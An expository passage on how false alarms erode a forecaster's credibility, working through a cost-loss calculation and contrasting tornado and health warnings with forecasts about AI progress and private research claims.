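The cost-loss rule can include lost credibility. In the earlier example, acting now at a 30 percent probability was worth 2 units. If every false alarm also did 3 units of damage to people's trust in later warnings, that would subtract an average of 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 units, and acting would no longer be worthwhile. A modest loss of credibility can therefore reverse a close decision, though it would barely matter when the response takes few resources and the risk is large.

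We don't know how large that effect is in AI. People under a tornado warning have minutes to take shelter, and by the next day they usually know whether a tornado came. An AI forecast may cover several years, and its audience is often a small number of officials and funders who can ask about the evidence. These officials and funders may be more forgiving than the public, but if a forecast has no deadline, a poor forecaster could keep her reputation for a long time. The health cases also differ from AI because regulators could study the same chemical for decades, whereas developers may replace an AI method before anyone finishes studying its effects.

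The credibility problem mainly affects public warnings. If the forecaster's paper claims to halve training compute, she can ask a funder to pay for a test at several model sizes. A negative result would cost the funder the price of the test and might make the funder slightly less patient with her. If she announces that AI will soon replace programmers and it doesn't, people may pay less attention when she has better evidence.
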